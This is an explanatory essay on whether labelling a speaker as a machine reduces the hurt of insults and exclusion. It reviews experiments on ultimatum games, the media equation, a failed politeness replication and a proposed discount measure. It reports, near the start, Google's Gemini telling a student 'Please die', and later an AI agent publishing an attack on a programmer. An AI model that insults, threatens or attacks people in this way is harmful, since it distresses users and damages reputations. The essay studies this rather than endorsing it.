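# Does knowing the speaker is a machine protect people from its social aggression?

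## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Chatbots, robots and other AI systems sometimes insult, threaten or shut out the people who use them. In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old college student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about ageing adults when it produced a message that addressed him as "you, human", called him a burden on society and ended "Please die. Please." Reddy knew the message came from a chatbot, and he had used Gemini several times before without trouble, but he told CBS News in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* that it scared him "for more than a day". In a second CBS News interview, *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, he said that his heart had raced at the time and that he had trouble sleeping in the following days. Google replied that large language models, the systems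 that generate a chatbot's text, sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one broke Google's policies, and that the company had acted to prevent similar ones.

Intuitively, knowing the speaker is a machine should make such a message hurt much less, since no person has judged you worthless. Whether it does, and by how much, matters for laws that require machines to disclose what they are, because disclosure can protect people from hostility only if knowing protects them. Reddy's case cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how he would have felt if a person had typed the same words; he might have been frightened for much longer.

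### What counts as social aggression

Psychologists have several overlapping terms for hostility that works through relationships and social standing. *An Integrated Review of Indirect, Relational, and Social Aggression* (Archer and Coyne, 2005) compared research on all three and concluded that the terms describe essentially one form of aggression, which aims to exclude a victim or damage the victim's status. Some researchers still distinguish between them. The review *How do we identify potential perpetrators of indirect bullying and how do we help them* uses "social aggression" only for turning a group against someone, and "relational aggression" for threats to end a friendship between two people.

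Both definitions are too narrow for machines, which mostly deal with people one at a time and have no friendship to withdraw in the ordinary sense. A wider, more useful definition of social aggression is behaviour that hurts through its social meaning, including insult, humiliation, exclusion, sexual harassment, threats and attacks on reputation. This leaves out harm by other routes. For example, CBS News recalled in its report on Reddy that Google's AI once recommended eating at least one small rock a day. That advice could have injured somebody, but not through any message about their worth. *When Does Rejection Trigger Aggression?* describes rejection, by contrast, as a form of communication which conveys that something about the person is undesirable and warrants exclusion.

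The wider definition also drops intent. *Maladaptive Aggression*, a review of aggression in children and adolescents, defines relational aggression, as is usual, by an intent to harm. Under that definition, Gemini's message may not count as aggression, and the question would be settled without any measurement. It is better to leave intent out of the definition and study, among other things, what the target believes about intent.

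### What the label could protect

A source label is what a person is told about whether the speaker is a human or a machine, whether or not it is true. The label could protect four different things, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for each.

One outcome to measure is how the target feels in the moment. *Expecting Exclusion* (Jauch, Büttner and colleagues) summarises an influential model in which signs of exclusion set off a fast alarm by default, with little deliberation, while circumstances and personality have more influence on what people feel later. If that is right, a label identifying the speaker as a machine should have the least effect in the first seconds. *Social pain by non-social agents* (Jauch, Rudert and Greifeneder, 2022) notes that earlier studies had found exclusion by computers to threaten people's basic needs about as much as exclusion by humans, but that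 it was less clear why.

People can be hurt by a machine's message and still see it as a product defect, so whether it hurt them is a separate question from how they later interpret it and whom they are angry with. Reddy blamed the manufacturer. He told CBS News that if an electrical device starts a fire, the company is held responsible. People who read about machine hostility also interpret it in ways that would not apply to a human bully. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) gave participants a scenario in which an AI said demoralising things to someone who already felt low. Sixteen of them (57%) called this bad behaviour. Some of those objected that the AI was "punching down", but more said it had failed as a service, either by not giving the positive response the user wanted or by offering emotional talk that they thought a machine should not offer.

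Aggression may also affect what people do. They may retaliate, give up on a task, do it worse, or stop using the service. Researchers need to measure this behavior directly instead of relying on a questionnaire, because a target might report feeling fine and still perform badly, or the reverse.

The final one is lasting harm, from Reddy's bad nights to depression or a damaged reputation. Telling the target that the speaker is a machine does almost nothing to protect their reputation, because the damage depends on what everyone else believes. When an AI agent published an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh, he could not control what its readers would conclude, whatever he knew about its author.

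### The two-by-two experiment

In the standard experiment, researchers prepare a hostile and a friendly version of the same exchange. They randomly assign each participant to one version and tell them, also at random, that the speaker is either a person or a machine. Within each version, the speaker's behaviour is the same whichever description participants are given.

Ludlage (2026) tested this question in *Does it matter who is rude?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. Each of 104 participants chatted for about four minutes with the same language model, which was instructed to be either friendly or dismissive and argumentative. Forty-four participants were told that their partner was another participant, and the other 60 knew it was a chatbot. When the model was presented as human, the software slowed its replies to the speed of an average typist and showed a typing indicator. This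 helped the deception, but it also meant that the groups differed in the pace of the chat as well as in what they were told about their partner. Afterwards, everyone rated twelve emotions from 1 to 5.

Such a study should test whether hostility adds less distress when the speaker is labelled a machine than when it is labelled a human. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. Comparing only the two hostile groups is not enough, because a label changes reactions to friendly messages too. A Springer Nature news release, *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, reports work by Anat Perry and colleagues in which people tended to reject emotional support from a chatbot unless it was falsely labelled human. So when a person feels bad after a machine's insult, part of that feeling may come from the label and would have been there even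 if the machine had paid a compliment.

The interaction can be turned into a proportion, the discount, or D:

D = 1 − (machine hostile − machine friendly) / (human hostile − human friendly)

Here are some invented scores for distress on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Friendly | Hostile | Added by hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Machine label, case A | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Machine label, case B | 3 | 9 | 6 |

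In case A, D = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, so the machine label removes 40% of the harm. Someone who compared only the hostile scores, 6 against 7, would conclude that the label hardly matters. In case B, D = 1 − 6/5 = −0.2, so hostility hurts a fifth more when it comes from a machine. That could happen if people took a machine's verdict on them to be impartial. A D of 1 would mean that machine hostility does no harm, and a D of 0 that the label makes no difference. The formula also works for scores that fall when people are hurt, such as self-esteem, because both differences then change sign. D is unreliable when human hostility barely upsets anybody, because the denominator is then close to zero and D can take almost any value.

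Ludlage's participants averaged 1.79 on negative emotion after a polite speaker labeled human and 3.20 after a rude one, a difference of 1.41. When the speaker was labeled a chatbot, the averages were 1.75 and 2.65, a difference of 0.90. D is therefore 1 − 0.90/1.41, or about 0.36. For anger alone, D is 0.44.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

A discount of a third or more is not small, but the interaction for negative emotion was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Ludlage therefore concluded that tone matters much more than who people think they are talking to, and that users seem to apply the same social expectations to chatbots as to humans.

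A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. Because the calculation assumes there is no difference, a high p-value cannot be evidence that the assumption is true, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. There may be a difference that the study was too small to detect. Dienes (2014) also argues in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* that no scientific conclusion follows automatically from a non-significant result. About half of papers get this wrong, according to Halsey.

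The Leiden data show that a non-significant result can be consistent with almost any theory. The thesis's means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for D that runs from about −0.13, where rudeness from a chatbot hurts slightly more than rudeness from a person, to 0.68, where it hurts about two thirds less.

The opposite error is to conclude that people discount hostility from a machine because hostility from a human produces a significant effect and hostility from a machine does not. Two nearly identical effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing*, insist that researchers compare the two effects directly, in one test. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* looked at studies that needed such a test to show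 that a treatment affected males and females differently, and found it in only 29% of them.

Ludlage ran the direct test, and for anger the result was significant (p = 0.034). But anger was one of twelve emotions tested separately, and a joint test across all twelve found no interaction (p = 0.50). The anger result may be real, but with twelve tests it could also have arisen by chance.

An equivalence test is one way to show that the label makes no meaningful difference. The researcher decides in advance what size of difference would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Jauch and colleagues did this for a related question, whether expecting to be excluded makes exclusion hurt less. They set the limit at 0.4 standard deviations for most of their studies, reasoning that exclusion itself has an effect of more than 1.4. With the same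 limit, a study of source labels could rule out reductions in that effect of more than roughly 30%, but not smaller ones. Jauch and colleagues stress that passing the test does not prove that no difference exists.

The other way is a Bayes factor, which asks how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. In the form that *Replication of null results* gives:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

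A Bayes factor of 5 means the data are five times as likely if the label makes no difference as they are if it does. A value of 1/5 means the reverse, and a value near 1 means the data don't favor either possibility. Halsey reports a common rule of thumb that 3 is moderate evidence and 10 is strong. A Bayes factor can therefore distinguish evidence that the label has no effect from an inconclusive result, which a p-value cannot. However, researchers must specify what an effect would look like to calculate it, and the result depends on what they specify.

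If the rival hypothesis for the Leiden study is that D lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the published figures favour a discount over no discount by a factor of roughly 1.8, which is too weak to support either side. Evidence this weak is common. *Bayes factor benefits for clinical psychology* recalculated published results in research on children and adolescents, and found that 43.6% of the non-significant ones leaned towards an effect, while half were "not worth a bare mention".

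### Disbelief and missing comparisons

Better statistics do not help if participants don't believe the label. Most studies use a computer to play the human, and some participants notice. Ten of the 44 participants whom Ludlage told to expect a human said, without being asked, that they doubted it, and others may have had doubts they didn't mention. In *The Social Learning-Generosity (SL-Gen) Task*, Delattre, Dale-Evans and colleagues (2026) told 553 young adults that their partners in an investment game were past participants whose answers had been recorded. The average belief rating was −1.1 on a scale from −10 (definite disbelief) to 10 (definite belief). Answering in their own words, 15.7% said they suspected a program or computer, and 10.5% said they suspected AI or bots.

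This sort of disbelief tends to shrink the measured discount. If some people in the "human" group think they are dealing with a machine and react accordingly, the two groups become more alike. In case A above, where the true D is 0.4, doubt among 23% of the human group (the share in Leiden) would lower the measured figure to 0.34, and doubt among half would lower it to 0.25. A modest amount of suspicion therefore does not ruin a study, but it does bias it towards finding that labels make no difference. Checking for this doubt is awkward. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* had participants rate, at the end, how far they thought each partner was "a real person". Ludlage avoided asking directly for fear of planting the doubt, and had to rely on what people volunteered.

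A second, more basic flaw is that some studies have no human comparison at all. *Excluded by robots* had one participant and two robots play a physical version of Cyberball, a ball-tossing game in which the other players stop throwing to the participant. Comparing excluded with included participants can show that robots can make people feel left out, but it supplies only the numerator of the fraction in D. Without a comparison in which people take the robots' place, the discount could be 10% or 90%.

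### Three predictions

Researchers and commentators hold three broad views of what D should be. The first is that people discount hostility from machines, so D should be well above zero. On this view, an insult hurts because of the judgement behind it, and a machine makes no judgements. The second is that people respond to social cues out of habit, whatever they know about the source, so D should be close to zero. The communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass called this the media equation, and the "computers as social actors" research programme grew up around it. The third is that D has no single value, because the harm depends on how attached the person is to the machine and how much of a mind they see in it. D might be near 1 for an unfamiliar customer-service bot and near zero or below for a companion chatbot.

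## The view that people discount hostility from machines

The argument for a large discount is that an insult hurts because it expresses the contempt of someone whose opinion counts, and most people think a machine has no opinion of them. Someone who knows that a machine produced the insult therefore has less reason to be hurt by it. For the same reason, hardly anybody takes offence at a parrot that has learned to say "idiot".

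This only covers the hurt that comes from the speaker's attitude. Remarks can also hurt because they are true, or because other people hear them. If a chatbot tells a student that their essay is muddled, and the student already suspected it, the chatbot's lack of contempt is not much comfort. So even people who accept all three steps should expect D to be below 1, and lower for plausible criticism than for plain abuse.

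The conclusion is also about whether people have reason to be hurt by a machine's hostility, and feelings do not always follow reasons. Someone standing on a glass floor high above a street can know that it will hold and still feel afraid. Whether people can similarly know that an insult came from a machine and still feel hurt is an empirical question.

### Do people think machines judge them?

The second step is a claim about what people believe. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 199 employed American adults whether they expected humans and AI systems to be capable of judging people negatively, disapproving of their behaviour and forming bad impressions of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, humans averaged 6.20 and AI 3.76. Raveendhran and Foulk attribute this very large gap to how little capacity for feeling people see in machines. But 3.76 is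 close to the middle of the scale, so participants on average neither agreed nor disagreed that AI can think badly of someone.

People also hold machines less responsible for what they do. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed the task equally well. The machines received less credit or blame, by about half a standard deviation. The difference was 0.63 standard deviations in the nine studies where people only imagined the encounter, but 0.19, which was not significant, in the three where it was live. With only three live studies, all in laboratories, and the imagined encounters all online, the setting might be the real cause. If the pattern holds, people are more confident that a machine is not responsible when they imagine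 dealing with it than when they actually do, which is when an insult would arrive.

### Unfair offers from people and computers

Some of the earliest evidence that people react less to bad treatment from a machine comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Somebody who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people reject offers of around 20% of the total about half the time, and participants' own accounts suggest that they often do so in anger. People therefore seem willing to give up money to answer a slight.

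Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, introduced each of 19 participants to ten people. The participant then played one round with each of them in a brain scanner, as well as ten rounds with a computer. Each round was for $10, and the two sets of offers were identical: five even splits, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1. A fixed procedure also generated the offers attributed to the people, but no participant voiced suspicion afterwards.

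Participants accepted every even split. They rejected the two lowest offers much more often when they thought a person had made them. The computer percentages below are implied by the test statistics that Sanfey and colleagues published.

| Offer out of $10 | Rejected from a person | Rejected from a computer | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 47% | 16% | 0.67 |
| $1 | 61% | 34% | 0.43 |

If rejections are a fair measure of harm, these are large discounts. Both differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated two responses from each of 19 people as 38 independent responses, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest. The discount was also smaller for the more insulting offer. With so few responses, that could easily be chance, but it runs counter to the hope that a label protects people best against the worst treatment.

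Treating rejections as a measure of hurt is a serious problem. A participant who turns down $1 from a person gives up a dollar to deprive that person of nine. A computer has no use for nine dollars, so rejecting its offer punishes nobody. Someone who felt equally insulted by both offers would still have a good reason to reject only the human one. Sanfey and colleagues concluded from the rejections that people had a stronger emotional reaction to unfair humans, but they did not ask the participants how they felt. People also reject unfair offers about as often when playing on behalf of somebody else as when playing for themselves, so they do not have to be the victim to reject one.

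The brain scans provide a partial answer. The anterior insula, which is active in pain, anger and disgust, responded more to unfair offers from people than to the same offers from the computer, and participants with a stronger response to unfair human offers rejected more of them. This fits the idea that the human offers hurt more. But the anterior insula is also active in hunger and thirst, so activity there does not identify a particular feeling. It could reflect anger as participants prepare to punish someone, and a person with nobody to punish might be less angry but just as hurt. A better test would have people rate each offer as it arrived, or remove the power to punish in both conditions.

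It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond unfair offers. Zhou and colleagues pooled 13 studies of strategic choices in economic games and found almost no difference between human and machine partners (0.09 standard deviations). The data favoured no difference by about four to one.

### Characters that people believe to be human

Research on virtual characters also supports this view. In *Avatars versus Agents*, Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015) combined experiments and found that characters had more social influence when people believed a human, rather than a computer, controlled them. If that belief strengthens the effect of everything a character does, it should strengthen the effect of its hostility too.

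Zhou and colleagues point out that the analysis measured "social influence" by combining impressions of the character, emotions, task performance and physiological measures into one average. That average could be well above zero even if the label had no effect on distress. When Zhou and colleagues analysed different responses separately, the results were more mixed. People liked machines less and thought them less competent. The closest of their measures to hurt was how pleasant the encounter felt. Across ten studies, encounters with machines felt 0.23 standard deviations less pleasant, but the confidence interval ran from 0.57 lower to 0.12 higher, and the Bayes factor was also inconclusive.

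Felnhofer, Knaust and colleagues (2023) found a similar split in 20 virtual-reality studies with 911 participants. Believing that a person controlled the character increased the feeling of being with somebody by 0.65 standard deviations and improved ratings of the character by 0.30, but had no detectable effect on how participants behaved towards it. Felnhofer and colleagues suggest that this belief affects deliberate responses but not automatic ones. If hurt is mostly automatic, these findings give little support to the view that people discount hostility from machines.

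One result in Zhou and colleagues' analysis is more favorable to the discount view. In cooperative interactions, people were about equally satisfied with human and machine partners. In oppositional ones, such as competitions, they were more satisfied with machines, by 0.49 standard deviations. This is roughly the pattern the view predicts. But only six studies were oppositional, and they may have differed from the cooperative ones in other ways. Competing against someone is also quite different from being insulted by them. People may like playing against a computer because losing to it is less embarrassing, or because they can stop whenever they want without being rude.

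### Fear of being judged

Raveendhran and Foulk's six main experiments, with 3,341 participants in total, bear more directly on the argument because the first three measured how much people worry about what the other party thinks of them.

In the first, 600 people imagined that they worked in a university bookstore and that a traffic jam had made them half an hour late. They listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude about it, then wrote about the incident. Half believed they were writing to a coworker and half to an AI system, but everyone heard the same supportive reply. On a scale from 1 to 5, fear of negative evaluation averaged 3.45 after support from the coworker and 3.00 after support from the AI. The AI group also reported less anxiety, less stress and fewer negative emotions.

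The second experiment, with 1,099 people, added a stranger who worked at a support hotline. Fear averaged 3.21 with the coworker, 3.12 with the stranger and 2.80 with the AI, and the difference between the two humans was not significant. These results suggest that people worry about a stranger's opinion nearly as much as a colleague's. This addresses a possible objection to the discount view, that a stranger's opinion arguably matters so little that people would have little contempt to discount when a machine takes the stranger's place.

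The first two experiments relied on an imagined workplace. In the third, 448 people described a bad encounter from their own lives and received one reply, from either a live person or a chatbot. Fear was again lower with the chatbot (1.39 against 1.74), but the two groups did not differ significantly in negative emotion, anxiety or stress. Raveendhran and Foulk had not predicted a difference, because the replies now varied in quality. As they expected, AI support was associated with less fear, and less fear with feeling better. But they measured fear and mood at the same point and did not manipulate fear, so people may have been less afraid because they felt better.

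The larger problem is that none of these machines was hostile. A human had been rude, and the AI offered support afterwards. Fear of negative evaluation is largely a fear of what somebody thinks but doesn't say. A coworker can send a kind message while privately thinking that you should have left home earlier, and it makes sense to worry less about this with an AI. But an insult expresses the bad opinion openly, so there is no hidden judgement to worry about. The AI label can then help only if it makes the stated opinion seem empty. It may well do that, but an experiment with a supportive machine cannot show it.

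### From kindness to hostility

The remaining support is more indirect. If words affect people because of the feeling behind them, a machine's sympathy should comfort less for the same reason that its insults should hurt less. Evidence that kind words have less effect when labeled as a machine's would then be evidence that hostile words do too.

The part about kindness is well supported. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote sympathetic replies to participants' emotional experiences, and the researchers attributed the replies to either a human or an AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions. Merely suspecting that the human had used AI made participants find a reply less empathic.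 The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This fits the argument from absent contempt, because those replies claim feelings that people doubt a machine has.

The AI label also weakens feelings of closeness, though not by much. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. Real students had written some of the partners' answers in advance, and a language model had written the others. The researchers labelled partners as human or AI independently of who had written the answers. Afterwards, participants rated their closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness. The average was 4.17 for partners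 labelled human and 3.72 for those labelled AI (p = 0.028). Closeness still grew during the conversation under the AI label, by about 1.0 point compared with 1.2 under the human label. If insults worked the same way, the label would reduce the hurt but leave most of it.

It is unclear whether people discount hostility from machines. Participants in the AI-label group also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words instead of 198, and people who wrote less felt less close. Kleinert and colleagues suspect that people were less motivated to make an effort with an AI. Less effort will weaken a friendship, which takes effort from both sides, but it may not protect people from insults, which can hurt someone who has made no effort at all.

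*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct reason to doubt that people who discount kindness from machines also discount hostility, because it covers both good and bad news. Its ten studies compared reactions to favourable and unfavourable decisions that people believed either an algorithm or a human had made. According to Rotterdam School of Management, these included decisions on loan and membership applications, and the studies measured what people thought of the company. A favourable decision pleased people less when it came from an algorithm, but this difference was smaller for unfavourable decisions. Penn Today reports that people were "equally unhappy" with unfavourable decisions from either source, but the paper's abstract says only that the difference was "mitigated", so a small one may remain.

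Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explained the pattern in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*. When people get what they want, they feel better if a human made the decision. When they don't, they protect their self-worth by blaming the decision-maker, "no matter who or what made the decision". How they do so depends on the decision-maker. A rejected applicant might decide that the employee was prejudiced, or that the algorithm was too crude to understand their case.

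If a machine label can weaken good news while leaving bad news about as unpleasant as before, then even overwhelming evidence about sympathy and friendship would not show that people discount hostility. Puntoni's explanation also suggests where the argument goes wrong. People are already good at dismissing humans who think badly of them, but the argument assumes that they are defenceless against human contempt and so are relieved to find out that the speaker is a machine. "It's only a program" is a good excuse for ignoring an insult, but it adds little for someone who would otherwise have thought "he's only jealous".

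The same asymmetry may also appear in virtual reality. Felnhofer and colleagues found that believing a human controlled a character added less to the feeling of being with somebody in negative tasks than in neutral ones, and improved ratings of the character most in positive tasks. The greater satisfaction with machine opponents points the other way, so the pattern is not universal.

Defenders of the discount view can reasonably reply that a loan refusal is not an insult. An employee can turn down an application without feeling any contempt for the applicant, and then there is none for the label to remove. Applicants might also think equally badly of the bank whether an employee or a machine refuses them, yet feel more humiliated by the employee. I would give little weight to the reply that losing the loan matters so much that it hides any effect of the label, because the loan was worth just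 as much to the people who got it, and the label did make a difference for them. But if a refusal is too unlike an insult to count against the discount, it is hard to see why a sympathetic message should count in its favour.

The asymmetry can also make D positive when a machine's insult leaves people feeling exactly as bad as a human's. Suppose distress after a friendly message is 2 under the human label and 4 under the machine label, because the machine's kindness gives no comfort, and distress after a hostile message is 7 under both. Hostility then adds 5 points under the human label and 3 under the machine label, so D is 0.4. Measuring from a neutral message would reveal the problem. If distress after that message were 4 under both labels, hostility would add 3 points under each, and D would be zero. In the Leiden experiment, people felt almost the same after friendly chats under both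 labels, so the apparent discount did come from the rude chats.

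## The view that people react to machines as they do to people

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that "media equal real life", meaning that people respond to computers and television in basically the same ways as they respond to real people and places, even when they think it would be silly to do so. The discount view assumes that how people feel about a remark depends on what they believe about the speaker, but Reeves and Nass argue that it mostly doesn't. They say that the equation applies to everyone, including technology experts, and that plain text on a screen is enough to produce the effect. When the book came out, they had 35 studies supporting the equation, and the work on computers became the "computers as social actors" programme, or CASA.

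Reeves and Nass offer an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that humans have existed, anything that behaved socially was a person, so brains had no need to check. They therefore describe media as "real first, and false only after we think about it". People can override this reaction by thinking, like someone at a horror film who keeps repeating that it is only a movie. But Reeves and Nass say that this takes effort, is hard to keep up, and tends not to happen when people are tired or distracted.

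### Crossing out the word "person"

Reeves and Nass describe their method as a recipe. They start with a social science finding about how people treat each other, for example that people like those who praise them, even when the praise is undeserved. They then replace the person giving the praise with a computer, both in the finding and in the original experiment, so that a computer tutor praises the students instead of a human one. If the new experiment gives the same result as the original, it supports their view that people react to computers as they do to people.

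This is an efficient way to generate experiments, but they usually leave out the human condition because other researchers have already run it, with different participants and materials. Like the Cyberball study with robots, an experiment on insults run this way could show that D is below 1, but not that it is close to 0, which the equation implies.

If a friend asks what you thought of their cooking, you will probably be kinder than if somebody else asks. In the best-known experiment, Reeves and Nass tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way. They recruited 22 people who used computers every day, many of whom could program. Each sat at a machine that displayed only text and buttons. It taught them 20 facts about Americans, tested them, marked the test and displayed a message saying it had done a great job as a tutor. Half then rated its performance on the same machine,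 and the other half rated it on a different machine across the room.

People who answered on the machine that had taught them rated it better on 20 of 22 adjectives. Their answers also varied less, which Reeves and Nass took as a sign that these participants were being less honest. When the researchers explained the prediction afterwards, every participant denied that they would ever change an answer to be polite to a computer. The researchers found the same effect when a paper questionnaire replaced the second machine, and when the computers spoke aloud.

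Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people return a computer's favours. Seventy-six participants searched for information they needed on a computer that gave them either very useful or mediocre results. A computer then asked them to compare colours on the screen, as many or as few as they liked, supposedly to help it build a palette suited to human eyes. Half did this on the computer that had run their search, and half on an identical one.

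After a useful search, people who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, against 5.9 for those who moved. They also worked longer (104 seconds against 60), made fewer mistakes and were in a better mood. After a poor search, those who stayed instead made more mistakes and felt worse than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation.

The results look almost too good, because the published test statistic for the number of comparisons implies a difference of nearly five standard deviations. That would require almost everyone in each group to have done about the same amount of voluntary work. The results could also have a less social explanation, since someone who has just watched a computer botch a search has good reason to doubt that it will do anything useful with their colour comparisons, and so may not take much care over them. People treat other unreliable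 tools this way without resenting them.

Another early experiment, reported in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), found that people used ordinary social rules to evaluate computers: it seems friendlier to praise others than yourself, and less friendly to criticise others than yourself. Criticism is closer to social aggression than a bad search is, but a person can find a machine unfriendly without being hurt by it.

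### Mindlessness

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explain these results by saying that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". In their account, people learn scripts, or routines, for common social situations, such as helping somebody who has helped them. A computer that uses words, takes turns and does a teacher's job gives cues that normally come from a person, and these cues prompt the user to follow a script without asking whether it fits. The user knows that computers have no feelings but doesn't use this knowledge when responding, which is why participants could be polite to a computer and sincerely deny it.

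Mindlessness differs from anthropomorphism, which Nass and Moon define as a "thoughtful, sincere belief" that an object has human characteristics. Their participants did not believe this. If they had, a label identifying the speaker as a machine would be more promising, because it could correct a mistaken belief but can do much less about a habit.

The theory has a large gap, which Nass and Moon acknowledged. It requires "enough cues" without specifying how many, and it "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur". In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) try to fill the gap by ranking the cues. They propose that a single cue is enough to make people respond socially if it is a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, or a humanlike or animal-like shape, while the effect of language depends on how it is used.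 If they are right, an insult typed by a chatbot should have a weaker automatic effect than one spoken by a robot. But Reeves and Nass found that people were no more polite to a computer that used a voice than to one that used text.

### What this predicts about hostility

People also learn scripts for insults early in life, such as responding to contempt with anger or shame. On this account, hostile words would trigger that reaction before knowledge about the speaker had any effect, so D should be close to zero in the first moments. It could rise later, once the target has had time to think "it's only a program", but it would rise less, and a label would help less, if the target were exhausted or preoccupied.

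Reeves and Nass wrote that when a technology breaks a rule of politeness, people take offense and do not treat it as a technical fault. They describe a software project in which a bug made an on-screen character suddenly disappear. According to the designers, users were disturbed because they felt that the character was angry and had walked out. This is only an anecdote, and experiments on exclusion by computers test the idea better.

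The prediction also affects how researchers should measure the discount. A questionnaire at the end of a session may detect a discount that did not exist when the insult arrived, because participants have had time to reflect. If the theory is right, asking people whether a chatbot's insult would upset them is even less useful, since everyone in the politeness experiment was confident but wrong about their own behaviour. That might be why people were more lenient towards machines in imagined encounters than in live ones in the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled.

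This view is weakest where it moves from manners to feelings. Many people thank a voice assistant out of habit and wouldn't care what it thought of them, so their politeness to a machine doesn't show that it can hurt them. Of the three experiments above, only Fogg and Nass's is known to have measured how participants felt, and the provocation was a disappointing web search rather than an insult.

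Defenders of the theory can also explain any result too easily. They can say that people responded mindlessly if a label makes no difference, or that people stopped to think if it makes a large one. Lombard and Xu make this problem worse by arguing that a study in which people do not treat machines as humans would not refute their version, because social responses to machines vary, just as responses to friends and strangers do. Researchers can test the theory only if they say in advance when the automatic reaction should end and measure distress on both sides of that point.

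### Were people responding to the programmer?

Some people who heard about the politeness experiment objected that they would be polite to a computer too, but only out of consideration for its programmer. If the participants were polite for that reason, they weren't treating the machine as a social actor. Likewise, someone who hears the programmer's contempt in a computer's insult has been insulted by a person, so being told that a machine produced the words will not help much.

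Reeves and Nass gave two replies. The first was that they had asked participants whether they were thinking of the programmer, and nobody said they were. This is awkward because Reeves and Nass had just argued that people cannot report why they respond socially to computers, so they can't dismiss what participants said about politeness and then rely on what the same people said about programmers. Their second, better reply was that participants assumed one programmer had written the software for both machines, so anybody who wanted to be nice to the programmer should have been equally nice on both.

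Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the objection that people who respond socially to a computer are thinking of its programmer. Everyone in their first experiment had an identical interaction with a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If the objection were right, both groups should have responded the same way, but their responses differed significantly. Responses also differed in a second experiment, which replaced the programmer with a person elsewhere on the network. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself.

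In these experiments, participants who thought they were dealing with a person responded differently from those who thought they were dealing with a machine, although nothing else had changed. This difference is good evidence against the programmer explanation, but it is also evidence against the strictest form of the media equation. If people reacted to computers exactly as they do to people, the description should not have mattered.

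Other experiments that varied the label had similar results. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, found that people in a structured text conversation behaved differently when they thought they were talking to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people tried harder to make a good impression on an interviewer they believed to be human. In the closeness experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, answers written by a language model created more closeness than answers written by students, but only when participants thought a human had written them. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge about the speaker makes no difference, though they don't show that people treat machines as mere tools.

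The programmer explanation may be weaker for chatbots than it was for the computers of the 1990s. A programmer wrote every sentence that the tutor displayed, whereas nobody at Google wrote the message that told Vidhay Reddy to die. Reddy held the company responsible for letting it happen, which is different from thinking that Google's engineers despised him.

### The failed replication

Nobody closely repeated the politeness experiment for almost thirty years, according to *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023). Researchers had run looser versions with smartphones, robots and voice assistants and got mixed results. Heyselaar used the original scripts with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, while the original experiment had 10 participants per group.

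| Average rating of the computer | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Heyselaar found neither the politeness effect nor the difference in how much the answers varied. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, compared with about 1.6 in the original study. A small politeness effect could remain, but it would be much smaller than the one described in textbooks.

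Heyselaar's explanation is that the effect occurs only while a technology is new. The original participants used computers for e-mail and word processing, and a machine that praised itself would have been new to them. People in 2022 had grown up with computers. Heyselaar points to similar declines elsewhere. Children initially learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. People who talked to the chatbot Mitsuku for three weeks found it less likeable and less believable each time.

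The novelty explanation has several problems. If people had stopped being polite to computers, the ratings on the same computer should have fallen to the honest level. In the table, they stayed where they were and the ratings on the different computer rose. Comparing levels between Stanford students in the 1990s and Dutch students in 2022 is risky, but the pattern fits another possibility that Heyselaar raises, that people now assume all computers are connected. Participants might have been polite on both machines because they thought the tutor would see their answers either way. Novelty also doesn't explain the original result well, because the excitement of a new technology should raise the ratings on both machines, not just one.

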